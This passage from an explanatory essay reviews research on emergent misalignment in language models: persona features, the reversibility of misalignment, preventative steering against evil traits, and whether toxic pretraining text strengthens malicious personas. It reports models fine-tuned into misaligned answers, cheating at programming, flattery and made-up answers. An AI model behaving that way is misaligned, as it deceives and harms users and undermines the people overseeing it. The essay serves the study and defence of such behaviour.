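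Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice could make a malicious character more active, which would raise the probability of all the bad advice at once instead of teaching each piece separately. The character's other habits would also become more likely. On this account, the model already contains something that can raise or lower its toxicity before fine-tuning, and an ordinary training procedure shifts it toward more toxicity.

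The same feature also helped the researchers detect misalignment, because its activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. When they mixed correct and incorrect training examples, the feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment tests still gave a score of zero. The tests first detected misalignment at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat at programming, even though that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

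The change was surprisingly easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. The same amount of training on good health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%. Some other kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. Still, if a little fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour this much in either direction, the durability premise looks doubtful.

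The results also hold to some extent in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four such models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma 3, strengthening one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the most effective feature did so only 16% of the time. About a fifth of the 126 features selected for their apparent meaning caused misalignment, while random features almost never did. Weakening one feature in Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to about 1%, but weakening the features that caused the most misalignment was not always effective.

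### Is there one handle or several?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues, who did not work on the 4chan study, dispute the idea that a model has a general evil character. They found that fine-tuned models gave more malicious answers to questions that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a question's distance from that data and the malice of the answer averaged −0.73. Models that the researchers only prompted to be evil showed no such pattern.

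They also compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned behaviour after different kinds of fine-tuning. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

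This doesn't rule out features that many misaligned models share, such as the one Wang and colleagues found, and the two groups worked on different models. But it suggests that a single toxicity direction may not cover every kind of abuse. For example, a developer might suppress the kind of racism found on a political forum and leave a model's sarcasm about disabled people untouched.

### Whether more toxic text strengthens the persona

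If a model learns malicious characters from pretraining text, adding abusive text might make those characters easier to bring out later. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that cause misalignment. These documents often dealt with villains, domination and coercion, and many came from opinion blogs or fan pages about fictional characters. The search can't establish that such documents created the features, and it used an open corpus because the models' developers haven't published their own.

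Fine-tuning finished models on these documents did not make them coherently misaligned. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on 1,000 questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material raised the rate to 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random documents led to a rate of 4.0%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pretraining to the role of the assistant. If so, documents about villains can teach a model the character, but the model also needs training examples in which the assistant behaves that way.

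Only pretraining experiments can show whether less of this text would help. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that all its models became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. No pretraining corpus gave consistent protection, whether the researchers had filtered out text about AI or added examples of good behaviour. But a filter for text about AI would have left in most text about human villains.

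Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, changed the amount of bad behaviour in pretraining directly, but only in an artificial setting. They trained a small model on invented tasks, each with two possible answers, one of which they arbitrarily labelled misaligned. They then trained the model to give the aligned answer everywhere, and finally fine-tuned it to give the misaligned one for a single task and subject.

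On the hardest task, this last step increased misaligned answers on other subjects by about 7 percentage points when 32.5% of the pretraining examples had been misaligned, and by about 15 points when all of them had. On the easiest task, the increase was between 15 and 18 points whatever the share of misaligned examples. So exposure in pretraining can make bad behaviour spread further when it returns, even after training has suppressed it. The model was trained on meaningless symbols, so these results shouldn't be used to predict the effects of 4chan text, but the experiment comes close to testing the durability premise, and its results are not encouraging.

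### Steering towards a bad trait in training

Preventative steering, a method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), offers better support for the idea that a model can benefit from contact with something bad. The researchers find a vector for a trait such as evil by subtracting the model's average internal activity on answers without the trait from its average on answers with it. They add this vector to the model's internal state during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) explains that supplying the trait from outside relieves the pressure on training to build it into the model's parameters.

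A simple example shows how this could leave a model with less of the trait than it had at the start. Let a be the model's own activity along the trait direction and ε the amount added from outside. Suppose the training data fits best when the total is 3, so the loss is

(a + ε − 3)²

Without steering, training moves a from 0 to 3. With ε = 2, it moves a only to 1. With ε = 4, training has to lower a to −1 to compensate, and a stays at −1 after the steering vector is removed.

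In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned it on malicious answers, then had another model rate how evil its new answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately evil answers | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Intensely evil answers | 91.7 | 33.3 |

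Steering also reduced a trait that the model already had. A model with an initial evil score of 34.3 dropped to 2.1 after further training on the moderately evil answers with the vector added. The vector's direction matters, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil in place. As in the example, the vector reversed the pressure that training put on the trait direction. But when the researchers removed that component of the training signal, the defence weakened without disappearing, so this reversal can't be the whole explanation.

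The method also interferes with harmless learning. When all the evil answers were in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to write in capitals 99.4% of the time, but steering at the strength used for the table cut this to 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the evil, but it also prevented the capitals.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) audited three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* and found the defence less complete for other traits. They fine-tuned the models on answers that flattered the user or made things up. Even at the highest steering strength, the models still scored between 28% and 95% on these traits. Steering also affected refusals, which it did not target. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, steering against made-up answers cut the success rate of harmful requests from 61% to 22%, but steering against flattery raised it from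 8.2% to 11.9%. These are single runs, so the smaller change could be noise.

General knowledge hardly changed in any of these experiments. A developer who checked only for lost ability would have concluded that the steering directions had no side effects, although the direction for made-up answers changed refusals far more than it changed the tendency to make up answers. Li and colleagues checked their steered models for side effects mainly by measuring the loss. They also ran an attack test, but only at the strongest steering setting, so they could have missed changes of this kind at weaker settings.

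Preventative steering shows that a good vector for a trait can keep that trait out of a model, which supports the premise about suppression. It gives less support to the case for training on 4chan text. The vector is applied only during training and then removed, whereas nobody removes what a model learned from forum posts in pretraining. The vectors also came from ordinary public models, which evidently already had usable directions for malice without anyone deliberately adding abusive text.

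### The careless speaker and the guided child

Li and colleagues compare a toxic model to a person who offends unintentionally because they don't know all the ways a remark can be toxic. Telling such people what a phrase implies often helps, because they would rather not offend. Someone who enjoys offending will use the same information to do it better. A base model has neither preference. It continues a text in whatever way its training makes likely, so an abusive opening often leads to more abuse.

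The comparison works better for a post-trained model, which may have learned to avoid obvious insults but still repeat stereotypes in calm language. If so, knowing more about toxicity should help most with veiled hate. The steered 4chan model's large advantage on ToxiGen is consistent with this, although its training text attacked many of the groups that ToxiGen covers.

Researchers could test this more directly by showing the clean model its own toxic completions, mixed with harmless ones, and asking which are toxic. If it misses most of the toxic ones, it may be writing them because it doesn't recognise toxicity, and more examples could help. If it recognises them, its toxic output has some other cause.

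Maini and colleagues compare their training data to an upbringing in which a child first meets mostly safe things, then learns about terrible ones in a classroom, and also learns to refuse people who mean harm. The passage cites no psychological research. A child in a classroom may already care about other people and the teacher's approval, whereas pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting the lesson's text.

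Unlike the example of the careless speaker, the lesson contains the teacher's attitude as well as the facts, so a model that learns to predict it also learns how someone who disapproves of cruelty talks about it. The experiment with the security class suggests that such framing matters, since the same insecure code had a very different effect when the request included a good reason for it. Raw forum posts carry their writers' attitudes, so a child who learned about racism only from 4chan would know a lot about it but probably wouldn't be kinder as a result.

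### From recognising toxicity to avoiding it

To avoid toxicity, a model must recognize it and also become less likely to produce harmful continuations when its internal state indicates toxicity. Pretraining on abusive threads may well make those continuations more likely, since one insult often follows another in such threads.

Each of the successful methods connects recognizing toxicity to avoiding it. With activation steering, the developer supplies that connection from outside, and the model itself has no disposition to avoid toxic text. DPO builds the connection into the model by making toxic answers less likely than harmless ones. Refusal dialogues and written verdicts can begin to teach it in pretraining, because in those texts something harmful leads to a refusal or a stop. Unlabelled 4chan posts can at most give these methods a clearer representation of toxicity to work with.

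Whether safety training makes a model's disposition to behave safely robust seems to depend on how the later training works. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But with reinforcement learning, where a grader rewarded bad answers, a reasoning model without safety training became substantially more misaligned than one with it.

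A model's disposition to avoid toxicity may come partly from the good characters it has learned. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features that became less active when GPT-4o learned to give bad advice. The feature that fell most is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies and on web pages that explain things or give instructions. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, and their answers stayed coherent.

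Many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when the researchers weakened them in the original model. They can therefore improve behaviour but do little to worsen it, whereas the toxicity direction can do both. If that holds in other models, developers may gain more from strengthening the character they want than from improving the model's representation of the one they don't. The pages that most activated the assistant feature were ordinary explanatory writing, which a toxicity filter is unlikely to remove.
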